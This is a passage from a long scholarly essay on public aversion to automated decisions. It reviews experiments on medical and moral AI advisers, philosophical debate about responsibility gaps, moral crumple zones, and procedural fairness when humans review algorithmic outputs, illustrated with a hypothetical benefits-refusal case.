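Longoni and Bonezzi's paper also started a dispute about how strong the resistance is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of its experiments. When the AI was much more accurate than the doctor at screening for skin cancer, the average rating was 5.97 on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed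 people always refuse AI, only that people count it against a provider that it is a machine, and weigh this together with accuracy and price.

Their conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between providers that differed in all three respects, supports the reply. Participants gave a machine an average weight of −29.78, but they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23. If the weights were normally distributed, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the machine at equal accuracy and price.

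### When the machine only recommends

People's approval of a doctor's decision seems to depend on whether a colleague or an AI recommended it, so a human mind at the final step may not be enough. The evidence comes from eight experiments with 5,837 participants, which Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues reported in 2025 in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*. Most of the experiments were about Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. The story is set in 2051, when machine learning has made medical predictions accurate. A human or robot doctor concludes that Andy will most likely never regain consciousness and either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated the decision itself on a 7-point scale.

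People approved more of a human doctor turning off the life support than of a robot doing so, by 0.76 points in an English-speaking sample and 0.52 points in a Czech one. In later experiments, one party made a recommendation, and another reviewed it and decided. Approval of turning off the life support was highest when both were human. When an AI took part, approval was on average 0.57 points lower in a Finnish sample and 0.77 points lower in an English-speaking one, including teams in which the AI only recommended and a physician decided. An experiment with 1,154 people tested all four combinations of human and machine. An AI recommender again lowered approval of turning off the life support, with no sign that the effect was smaller when a human decided.

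This is hard to reconcile with Longoni and Bonezzi's result and with the 64 people who wanted Dr. Jones to have HealthComp's advice. But those participants were considering which care to use or who should decide, before anything had happened, whereas Laakasuo and colleagues' participants were judging an act that ended a man's life. Someone can want doctors to consult an AI and still feel uneasy when its recommendation leads to a death.

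Laakasuo and colleagues report two conditions in which the gap in approval between human and robot disappeared. In one, the decision was to keep Andy's life support on, and people approved of it about equally whoever made it. This result appeared in the English-speaking and Czech samples and again in the experiment with all four combinations.

The other condition was removing a respirator from a conscious patient who had asked to die. The evidence for this exception is weak, because the gap was 0.29 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so it could be zero or as large as the 0.43 found across all the treatments in that experiment. The patient had asked to die in every version, but the human kept a significant advantage in the other three, including the lethal injection version. (The paper's abstract lists lethal injection among the exceptions, but its results contradict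 this.) A patient's consent is therefore not enough to make people indifferent between a human and a robot.

The result for keeping life support on is a bigger problem for Bigman and Gray. If people object to any decider without a mind, they should object whether the machine keeps life support on or turns it off. A defender could reply that ending a life requires moral judgement, while continuing treatment does not because it leaves the question open. That is plausible, but the explanation then needs a way to tell in advance which decisions require a mind, and it does not yet have one.

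Laakasuo and colleagues also discuss an explanation that doesn't involve minds. Turning off life support by mistake is irreversible, unlike keeping it on by mistake, so people who doubt the robot's prognosis will want it to keep life support on. One of their experiments partly supports this. When participants read that both the human and the robot were precise and that colleagues praised them, the gap between the two for turning off life support shrank to an insignificant 0.15 points. But a gap of 0.47 points then appeared for keeping it on, even though the explanation predicts that people would accept this cautious choice from a robot. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that none of their hypotheses held consistently and treat all the experiments as exploratory.

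### Machines that give moral advice

Andy's doctors needed a medical prediction as well as a moral judgement. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,604 participants, on advice that was almost purely moral. In one dilemma, someone must decide whether to redirect poisonous gas away from six patients and into a room where it will kill one soldier. A human or AI adviser recommended either the utilitarian option, which is the act with the best overall consequences, or refusing to kill whatever the consequences.

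In the first experiment, with 1,008 people in the United Kingdom, participants trusted the AI less than the human who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI in future and would blame a person more for following its advice. The difference in trust remained after Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Even people who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human.

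Bigman and Gray could not rule out this expectation by stating the outcome of a single operation. It may come from a belief that AI is utilitarian. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that, across four experiments, people expected AI to be more utilitarian and trusted advisers less, including human ones, for being utilitarian. Some of the distrust is therefore about what a machine will recommend, and a machine with a record of less utilitarian recommendations might avoid it without seeming any more capable of feeling.

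Distrust of moral advice is still compatible with the mind explanation, because an AI that recommends killing one soldier to save six patients, or turning off life support, has made a moral judgement even if someone else acts on it. A narrower version of the explanation could also still be true, in which people accept machines that supply facts and resist machines that supply verdicts, whoever makes the final decision. Ines might then accept an officer who reads "12 percent" and object to one who reads "refuse", although both officers are free to disagree with the software. The main evidence against this version is that most participants in the surgery study wanted Dr. Jones to have HealthComp's *recommendation*. The narrower version remains a guess because none of these experiments compares a machine's estimate with its verdict while keeping the human decider the same.

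### Perceived mind in the age of chatbots

Bigman and Gray's parole study, published in 2018, showed participants a picture of a supercomputer. Many people have since talked to software that jokes and consoles, and they may see more mind in it. Newer research at least suggests that the way software talks affects how much mind people see in it. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment with a warm chatbot and a competent one. When little was at stake, participants tended to see more capacity for moral emotion in the warm chatbot. When the stakes were high, they saw more agency and more emotional capacity in the competent one, especially if it recommended accepting a serious harm to prevent a greater one.

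People thought a chatbot that reasoned well was also more able to feel, which suggests that they do not judge thinking and feeling separately. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make automated decisions acceptable by giving the software a kind voice, the approach tested in Study 8. The surgery in that study was a high-stakes case, where a careful explanation might have made HealthComp seem to have more of a mind than an emotional voice did.

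However, people who attribute more agency to a machine do not necessarily trust its moral decisions more. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, starts from the philosophical claim that a more intelligent agent is not necessarily a more moral one. People who share that view could come to see AI as a very good thinker and still be no more willing to let it decide about parole.

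## The view that nobody answers for a machine's decision

People might be more willing to let software decide about parole if somebody had to answer for the decisions that went wrong. That would explain why they welcome advice from software, since an officer still makes the decision and can answer for it.

To test this view, suppose that Marek, a warehouse worker, hurts his back and applies for sickness benefit. The agency bought its software from a private contractor, who trained it on past cases to pick out people who claim while working in secret. Marek has just received a lump sum of holiday pay owed by his old employer. In the past cases, lump sums usually came from undeclared work, so the software wrongly refuses his claim, and he falls two months behind with his rent. Nobody read his file, and nobody at the agency or the contractor ever wrote a rule about lump sums.

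### Control, foresight and punishment

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some cases like this, we cannot justly blame anyone. He starts from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely have acted otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual has control and takes on the responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, he can blame whoever made it.

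Nobody can write a manual that predicts what a machine will do if it keeps learning while it works. Matthias describes an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but nobody could have used that proof to predict this particular wait. Nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame, a situation known as the responsibility gap.

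Marek's case fits the argument only partly, because an agency can stop its software from learning before using it to judge anyone, and can then test it as long as it likes. Matthias would answer that testing shows only how a trained network responds to the cases tried, since the network doesn't store what it has learned as readable rules. The agency may know that 97 percent of its refusals are correct but be unable to tell that Marek's is wrong.

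Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, added the question of punishment. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and the more it learns from experience, the less they control its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. We hold an officer responsible for ordering artillery fire that he knows may land off target, but shells don't choose their targets, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon does, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Holding the weapon itself responsible would mean punishing it, which makes sense only if it can suffer.

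Marek has trouble finding anyone to hold responsible. The contractor warned the agency that the software makes mistakes, and the agency's director never saw Marek's file. The agency could delete the software, but he would hardly feel that anyone had been punished for his two months of arrears.

However, both arguments extend beyond fully automated decisions. Sparrow says that a version of the problem remains when a human makes the final decision but relies on an AI's information. If a fighter pilot's computer sorts the aircraft on the display into friends and enemies and gets one wrong, it is unclear whether we can blame the pilot. A caseworker who refuses Marek because the software rates him a probable fraud is in much the same position. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert check every diagnosis by a machine that detects lung cancer and take responsibility for it, but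 he dismisses the idea because the machine is meant for places that have no such expert. Anyone who objects to automated decisions for these reasons should therefore have some of the same doubts about software that advises, though most participants in Bigman and Gray's surgery study did not seem to.

### Blame, reasons and duties

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing. The last column applies them to Marek.

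| Gap | What is missing | In Marek's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everybody took reasonable care, and the refusal was still wrong |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The clerk who answers the telephone has no idea why the software refused him |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain themselves to a public body that can impose consequences | Parliament asks the agency, which refers it to the contractor, which pleads trade secrets |
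| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | The engineers thought only about catching fraud |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about the culpability gap. The other gaps don't depend on a machine that learns. Bureaucracies had them before AI, because so many people contribute to a decision that none of them can account for the whole. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion has moved from caseworkers to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who supply the data. Many of these programmers and analysts work for private firms that are not politically accountable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain why their systems for allocating welfare in some American states had failed.

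This describes Marek's trouble better than the lift story. He may not want anyone punished, but he wants to know why the agency refused him, and he wants somebody to be obliged to tell him. Software far simpler than his agency's can leave people in the same position. Australia's Robodebt scheme did so with little more than an averaging rule.

### Whether the gap is real

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher starts from people's desire to punish, whether or not that desire is justified. He cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want a punishment in proportion to the wrong. As machines cause more harm, he expects people to look for culprits among the machines and their makers. But he thinks only intent, recklessness or gross negligence deserves this kind of punishment, so people will often want to punish when no one deserves it, which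 he calls a retribution gap.

A compensation gap is much easier to close. The law can make a machine's owner pay whether or not the owner was careless, or an insurance fund can pay. The agency can pay Marek his benefit and cover his arrears without finding anyone guilty. That may be enough for most people who are refused benefits, though if Marek had lost his home he would probably want more than money.

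Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher's later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument. Nothing is missing if some human deserves blame, or if the machine cannot deserve it and no human does, because in that case the demand for a culprit was a mistake. Danaher had already accepted part of this, granting that strict believers in retribution need not worry when nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries about what people do with a demand that nobody can meet. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for courts that cannot give them a culprit.

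Tigard's argument may well show that Marek is not entitled to have someone to blame. It doesn't weaken his claim to an explanation, because he would have that claim even if everyone had behaved perfectly.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that gaps may exist but asks when they could arise. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to foresee the risks is to blame for any injuries it causes, however unpredictable the vehicle is. If autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice, a gap can arise only where everybody took due care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to name behaviour that we would blame someone for if the machine were ordinary, but would excuse because the machine is autonomous.

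Marek's refusal could be the result of carelessness or an accident. If the agency never tried the software on people with irregular payments, it was careless, and somebody there deserves blame. If it tested it on thousands of them and found nothing wrong, the refusal looks more like an accident. This reply is the most persuasive, because it is easy to imagine an agency skipping such tests and hard to believe that many run them.

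Its weak point is the phrase "due care". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this against Simpson and Müller, two philosophers who compare AI with bridges. Sometimes a bridge collapses and nobody is to blame, and we accept that if its builders kept the risk as low as was feasible. But engineers have long had standards of care for bridges, and lawyers are arguing about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. Until somebody does, Marek's agency can call almost any amount of testing reasonable.

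Himmelreich, who also denies that gaps arise, defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a human who did the same thing would have been. Königs objects that this depends on which human one imagines. A caseworker who refused Marek out of spite would be responsible, while one who was careful but misread an ambiguous payslip might not be.

Comparing the machine with a human also raises a problem for Matthias. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call missing knowledge and control "a red herring", because cognitive science finds that people have very similar problems with both. A caseworker may not be able to say why Marek's file struck her as suspicious. Vallor and Vierkant write of a "vulnerability gap" instead. One way to understand this is that the caseworker can feel ashamed when Marek confronts her, whereas the software has nothing at stake.

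Königs also argues that any responsibility gaps that exist are harmless. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree mostly about what "gap" means, since Königs says in a footnote that if gaps are bad by definition, he would deny that there are any.

### Accepting the blame in advance

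If nobody deserves the blame, somebody could still agree to take it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. (Not everyone agrees that this is possible. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* is about whether people can take on responsibility simply by saying that they do.)

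Danaher discusses a similar proposal, under which senior managers would answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. He warns that it can punish people who don't deserve it. Many think this happened to the Japanese general Yamashita, who was executed for his troops' crimes although he had allegedly lost contact with them and not known about the crimes. He also fears that the rule would slow useful technology and be hard to apply to software built by scattered groups with no clear hierarchy.

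These objections have less force against a benefits agency than against an army. The director would risk her job over Marek's refusal, not her life. Her salary partly pays her for that risk, and she could have declined the post. She is also easy to find. Making her liable in advance would give her a strong motive to have the software tested, and it would get Marek his money. But it would not get him a reason for the refusal, because accepting liability for a decision doesn't help her understand it. Accountability requires an explanation as well as consequences, so advance liability provides only part of it.

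### Whom people blame

The philosophers' argument can explain aversion only if ordinary people reason similarly. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this by turning Sparrow's thought experiment into a vignette. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The 307 participants came from the United States, Japan and Germany. Half read about an experienced human pilot, and half about an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They used 7-point scales to rate how responsible the pilot and the general were.

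Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or an AI carried it out. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot (d = 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany), but rated it above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI (d between 0.58 and 0.73). Kneer and Christen write in one passage that people partly excuse a commander who works with an autonomous system, but their participants' ratings contradict this. The average responsibility of pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions.

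People assigned about as much total blame for a machine's crime as for a human's but divided it differently, so they do not seem to see a gap in responsibility. With 307 participants, the margin of error on d is about 0.22 either way, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in the total. A bigger problem for the victims is that much of the blame fell on the AI, which cannot apologise, pay or go to prison. The general who sent the AI still received less blame than the human pilot did. Kneer and Christen connect this with work by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), who found that people in charge escape more punishment when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to a person.

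It is also unclear what people mean when they give an AI five out of seven for moral responsibility. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility separately so that participants wouldn't confuse the two. Yet in the interviews reported in *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, participants generally thought that only humans bear moral responsibility. They also thought that having an accountable person mattered more when a system was highly complex, because its users understand so little of what it might do. This is very close to the accountability explanation, but what people say when a researcher asks them to reflect may differ from what influences them when they receive a refusal.

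Discrimination seems to draw less blame when an algorithm is involved. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies about companies whose hiring disadvantaged women. People were less outraged when an algorithm had made the selection than when a person had, and they held the company less responsible. In the last study, they also considered the company less legally liable. The researchers attribute this to perceived motive, since people are less likely to assume prejudice in an algorithm than in a human who rejects women.

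In the bombing study, by contrast, people blamed the person in charge more for using a machine. The difference may come from the kind of wrong involved. Bombing men who are surrendering is an atrocity whatever the reason, but whether a rejection looks like bigotry depends on what people think was behind it. Marek's refusal is probably closer to the hiring case, since a caseworker who called him a cheat would insult him in a way that a wrong classification does not. If so, the agency would face less anger for an automated refusal than for a caseworker's. People can object to giving software a power and still be less angry when software misuses it than when a person does, so weaker outrage is compatible with aversion, though it makes aversion harder to explain as frustrated anger.

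An organisation could take advantage of the way people blame robots. Danaher cites studies in which people blamed a robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained its actions. He points out that a manufacturer who wanted to avoid blame would have a reason to build robots that people would blame instead.

There is better evidence that people value sharing responsibility with a human when the decision is their own. In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to imagine that a physician or a computer program had advised them for or against an operation. Participants were more willing to follow the physician's advice, and following it made them feel less responsible for the decision, whereas following the computer's advice did not. A doctor who passes on an AI's recommendation may therefore let patients share responsibility in a way that the AI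 alone cannot. Participants received advice in both conditions, however, so the result explains why they would prefer a human adviser to a computer, but not why they would mind a computer's decision more than its advice.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

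One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that height, had to do so at night with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about their errors, but the automation also contributed by leaving them out of practice and then switching off in difficult conditions.

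Awad and colleagues (2020) found a related pattern in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. The driver in these stories was at fault, so it isn't unfair to blame him, but his mistake seems to draw attention away from the machine's mistake and from the people who built the machine.

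Sparrow concluded that autonomous weapons must be unfair either to their victims, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for things he could not control. In practice, an institution can choose between the two, and it is usually easier to blame the officer. Suppose that a caseworker at Marek's agency must approve each refusal but, like the overloaded loan officer, has no time to read the files. If a newspaper takes up Marek's case, the agency can say that a trained member of staff approved the refusal, and it can discipline her. She cannot tell Marek why he was refused, because she saw only the software's draft, and she had no say in how the contractor trained the software or how many drafts she got.

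Here a human in the loop gives people someone to blame without giving them accountability. Even a reviewer who catches many mistakes cannot answer for the training data or the contract. The people who could are further from Marek, and her signature makes it easier for them to stay there.

If accountability explains the distrust, it is still unclear what kind of accountability people want. If they want somebody who can explain a decision and correct it, they should dislike the overloaded caseworker nearly as much as software that decides alone. The caseworker is enough if they only want a named person attached to the decision. The blame experiments don't settle this, because they all measure blame after the harm rather than which arrangement people would accept beforehand.

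### Changing who answers and nothing else

A decisive experiment would compare automated decisions that differ only in who has to answer for them. Two groups would read about a fully automated refusal like Marek's. One would learn that a named official must explain each refusal on request and can lose her job over bad ones, and the other would learn that nobody has to answer for the refusals. A third group would read about a caseworker who decides alone. If missing accountability explains the aversion, adding the accountable official should raise acceptance most of the way to the caseworker's level. If people object because software has no mind, adding her should make little difference.

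Very few experiments resemble this design. The closest is a vignette experiment published in 2025, in which 978 people in China imagined they were about to receive a welfare payment. In every version, an AI system worked out the amount and staff at the social security office confirmed it. The researchers varied who had to give an account of the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who could demand one (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant judged three of the nine combinations for trust, fairness and acceptance.

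Participants preferred that humans rather than the AI answer for the decision, and officials rather than developers. They also preferred that citizens ask the questions, rather than experts or political leaders. These differences were all tiny. For trust, d was 0.03 for humans over the AI and 0.15 for officials over developers. The researchers suggest that these effects are a lower bound, since nothing went wrong in the story and people tend to demand accountability after a failure. That is plausible, and Marek would surely care more about who answers than someone whose payment arrived on time would.

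The experiment is also weak evidence against the explanation for other reasons. Staff confirmed the amount in every version, so participants could assume that a human would answer for it regardless of what the vignette stated. Someone was accountable in every version, so the experiment compares one kind of accountability with another and cannot show how much people would mind having none. It also excluded 578 of the 1,672 people recruited because they failed an attention check that asked who answered to whom in the story they had just read. If a third of paid participants missed this when the experiment was designed around it, an official's name at the foot of a refusal letter may do little to reassure the recipient.

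## The view that machine procedures are unfair to the person judged

Nobody at the agency asked Marek about the lump sum, which he could have explained in one sentence. Some researchers think people dislike automated decisions largely because of omissions like this. Software that decides alone usually gives the person no chance to speak, misses whatever is unusual about the case and cannot reconsider. People accept advice from the same software more easily because a caseworker who reads it can still call Marek before she decides.

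### What makes a procedure seem fair

This explanation comes from research on procedural justice. In the 1970s, the psychologists Thibaut and Walker ran mock trials and found that people cared about the chance to present their side as well as about the verdict. Tyler later interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly accepted unfavourable results more readily and saw the authorities as more legitimate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) explain in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* that people look at both how an authority reaches its decisions and whether it treats them with dignity. They may take either as a sign of their standing in the community.

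People seem to value being heard even when it cannot change the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 by giving students a work target. Some students could comment before the target was final, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented before thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards, when it could no longer make any difference, still thought it fairer than those who never commented did. An agency could therefore make its procedure seem somewhat fairer by adding a comment box to Marek's form, even if the software ignored what he wrote.

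In 1980 the psychologist Leventhal listed six criteria for a fair procedure: consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representativeness (it considers the concerns of everyone affected) and ethicality (it respects accepted moral standards). Software does best on consistency. Marek's agency can use it to apply the same rule to every claim, which an office full of caseworkers would find hard.

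Software also can't favour its friends or benefit from refusing someone. In a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, workers got their lists of items to collect from either a computer terminal or a human manager. Those who used the terminal thought the lists were fairer, and they worked almost 20 percent more efficiently. A similar belief may explain why most participants in the experiment on redistributing earnings chose the algorithm. According to Live Science, the researchers think people see algorithms as lacking subjective judgement and therefore as more objective.

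Software has no self-interest, but it can still be biased, since software that learns from past cases can pick up the prejudices of the caseworkers who decided them. People still tend to think AI is more impartial than humans. In experiments on allocating scarce resources, participants valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it, yet preferred a human to decide. Their preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias. People seem to know about this advantage of software but give it little weight until something reminds them of it.

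Other research on scarce goods is more favourable to machines. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, call autonomous technology a "compelling alternative to humans". An algorithm might also replace procedures other than an attentive official's judgement. Schools often allocate scarce help by fixed rules, lotteries or petitions, and Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, compared a predictive algorithm with all of these as well as with professional judgement. Parents who reject an algorithm because it gives them no hearing ought to reject a lottery for the same reason.

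The other criteria are harder for software to meet. It may use everything in Marek's file accurately, but the file doesn't record what the lump sum was for. Nobody consulted claimants about what the software should look for, and without an appeal to a person, Marek has no way to correct the mistake. Ethicality is also a problem. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome, and that people object to this when the choice involves a moral trade-off, such as catching more cheats at the cost of refusing some honest claimants.

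### What people say they miss

Laypeople raise much the same points as Leventhal. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans how acceptable it was for a human or an automated system to make a decision. Each participant considered one of four cases. For a job application, 76 percent found the human at least somewhat acceptable, and 44 percent said the same of the automated system. The figures were about 73 and 46 percent for a mortgage, 46 and 33 percent for a prison sentence, and 49 and 48 percent for a medical insurance premium.

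Participants who favoured the human wrote that a person can see past the figures, for example when an immigrant or a gig worker has no long credit history. One pointed out that it is hard to appeal against an assessment nobody understands. Those who favoured the automated system wrote that it would treat everyone alike and had no moods, while an employee might judge by appearance or have a quota to meet. Such doubts may be why the gap vanished for insurance, where customers have little reason to expect the insurer's employee to be on their side. (Members of minority groups found automated sentencing less acceptable than other participants did.)

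Bosri and colleagues also made participants choose between accuracy and freedom from bias. Between 68 percent (for the job) and 80 percent (for the prison sentence) chose a more accurate system even though it moderately or strongly favoured one group of people. This is only weak evidence against the view that unfairness drives the aversion, because the only system with no favouritism gave "highly incorrect" results, and few people would call a sentence fair if it was far too long. The choice was also about who gets good results (distributive fairness), so it shows little about how people want a decision made.

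How fair people think an algorithm is also depends on the task. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) described a manager or an algorithm making decisions at work. Participants thought the two were about equally fair at assigning tasks and drawing up schedules, which seem to need only mechanical skills. For hiring and evaluating performance, which seem to need human skills, they thought the algorithm was less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about it. Some found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them. Nagtegaal (2021) found a sharper contrast among public employees, who thought a human was fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify and an algorithm was fairer for simple ones.

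*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and one with 1,654 people in an organisation. People thought decisions about employees were less fair when an algorithm made them than when a human made identical ones, because they felt the algorithm reduced people to numbers and left out qualities and circumstances it could not count. This concern resembles uniqueness neglect, the worry that a medical AI will overlook what is special about a patient.

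This explanation is hard to separate from doubts about accuracy. Newman and colleagues' participants assumed that an algorithm uses less accurate information because it leaves so much out. If Ines objects that the bank's software has reduced her bakery to a 12 percent risk, she may mean that this is disrespectful, or that the figure is wrong because it leaves out her summer trade. If the bank proved that the estimate was right, only the objection about disrespect would remain.

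*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. Decisions by algorithms were associated with lower ratings of justice, fairness and trust. People also found the organisation less attractive and were less inclined to pursue a job there, so an employer that saves money on screening may lose some of the applicants it wanted. These reactions varied with the type of interaction and the extent of the decision.

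### How much the human has to do

If people distrust machine decisions because the procedure is unfair, they should care about what the human in it does. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested this with 1,598 Americans, who each rated the fairness of one of four procedures from 1 to 7. Participants read about their procedure in three settings: choosing areas where the police would search everybody for weapons, admitting pupils to a school, and sending refugees to places where they were likely to find work.

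| Who decides | Policing | School | Refugees | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| A human who gets the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| A human who usually follows the algorithm and sometimes makes their own assessment | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone, which no human can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

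The experiment compares an algorithm that advises with one that decides, on the same tasks, which the meta-analyses could not do. The algorithm alone scores lower than a human who has an algorithm but always makes their own assessment (d of about 0.36). It scores only slightly lower than a human without an algorithm (d of about 0.16), and this difference is almost the same as Li and colleagues' average. Both figures use the standard deviation of 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in a power calculation. Each participant saw only one procedure, so the high score for the combination can't come from people picking a safe-looking compromise, as they may have done in Bigman and Gray's surgery study.

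Participants rated the algorithm alone 0.56 points less fair than the human who studied every case. The human who usually followed the algorithm fell between them, 0.36 points below the human who studied every case and 0.20 points above the algorithm alone. People therefore seem to value a human who does the work more than one who merely has the authority to overrule. But they thought the human who usually followed the algorithm was about as fair as a human working alone, so they did not insist on a full human assessment of every case.

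Being heard cannot explain all of these ratings. In the policing story, the officer studies past assaults and doesn't speak to the people the police will search. Yet the officer who always made a separate assessment scored 0.52 points higher than the algorithm alone, close to the differences of 0.59 for the school and 0.58 for refugees. Participants may have valued the care of a second assessment, or human judgement in itself.

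Participants expected the most accurate assessments when a human always worked alongside the algorithm, which explains much of why they rated that procedure fairer than a human alone. Perceived accuracy doesn't explain why they rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human. They thought the two were about equally accurate, and the gap in fairness hardly changed when Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for accuracy. Their mediation analysis has the same weakness as Bigman and Gray's, since the same people rated accuracy and fairness one after the other, but it is evidence that something besides expected mistakes makes full automation seem unfair.

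When the decision was where police should search, participants rated an officer's choice no fairer than the algorithm's. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach connect this with declining trust in the police after abuses such as the murder of George Floyd. Participants rated full automation the least fair of the four procedures, but on average they did not consider it unfair, since all four scored above the midpoint of 4 in every setting. They wanted each procedure about as much for cases that affected them personally as for the general public, though they only imagined being affected.

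*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), found a larger difference. The study was about software that Amsterdam planned to use to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the software flagged a suspicious property, and a civil servant examined the case and decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the software made that decision alone. The 223 participants rated the version with the civil servant 1.25 points fairer on a 7-point scale. They also judged it higher in ability, benevolence and integrity.

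Earlier experiments had found no such difference. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this is because the human in those experiments only supervised the software and stepped in when necessary, much like the loan officer with a veto. In the holiday rental study, the civil servant made every decision. This explanation fits the low value Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants put on a human who usually followed the algorithm. But Yurrita and colleagues did not test a supervising civil servant, and they measured people's reactions differently from the earlier studies, so it is still uncertain why the results differ.

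Before the experiment, they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes and so might receive such a letter. Several said that software cannot consider context or let an owner argue. One admitted that owners might lie to a civil servant, but said "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue". Eight thought civil servants could correct the software's errors.

The ratings support this only in part. People who thought the decider more able or more principled also thought the procedure fairer, but ratings of benevolence did not significantly predict fairness once the analysis included the other two. Even for the version with a civil servant, the average benevolence rating was below the midpoint. If people mainly wanted kindness from an official, benevolence should have mattered more. They may have wanted someone competent to check the facts, or seen little kindness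 in a warning letter regardless of who sent it.

Officials seem to care even more than citizens about keeping a human involved. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments on child protection services with 842 senior Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Openness about the algorithm and human discretion over the decision each made the procedure seem more legitimate, especially to administrators. *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier paper on the project, had predicted that citizens would be more reluctant than civil servants to leave decisions to an algorithm and would value openness more. One possible reason for the actual result is that the discretion belongs to administrators, so they have more to lose when software takes it away.

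### Whether people want a human or a reason

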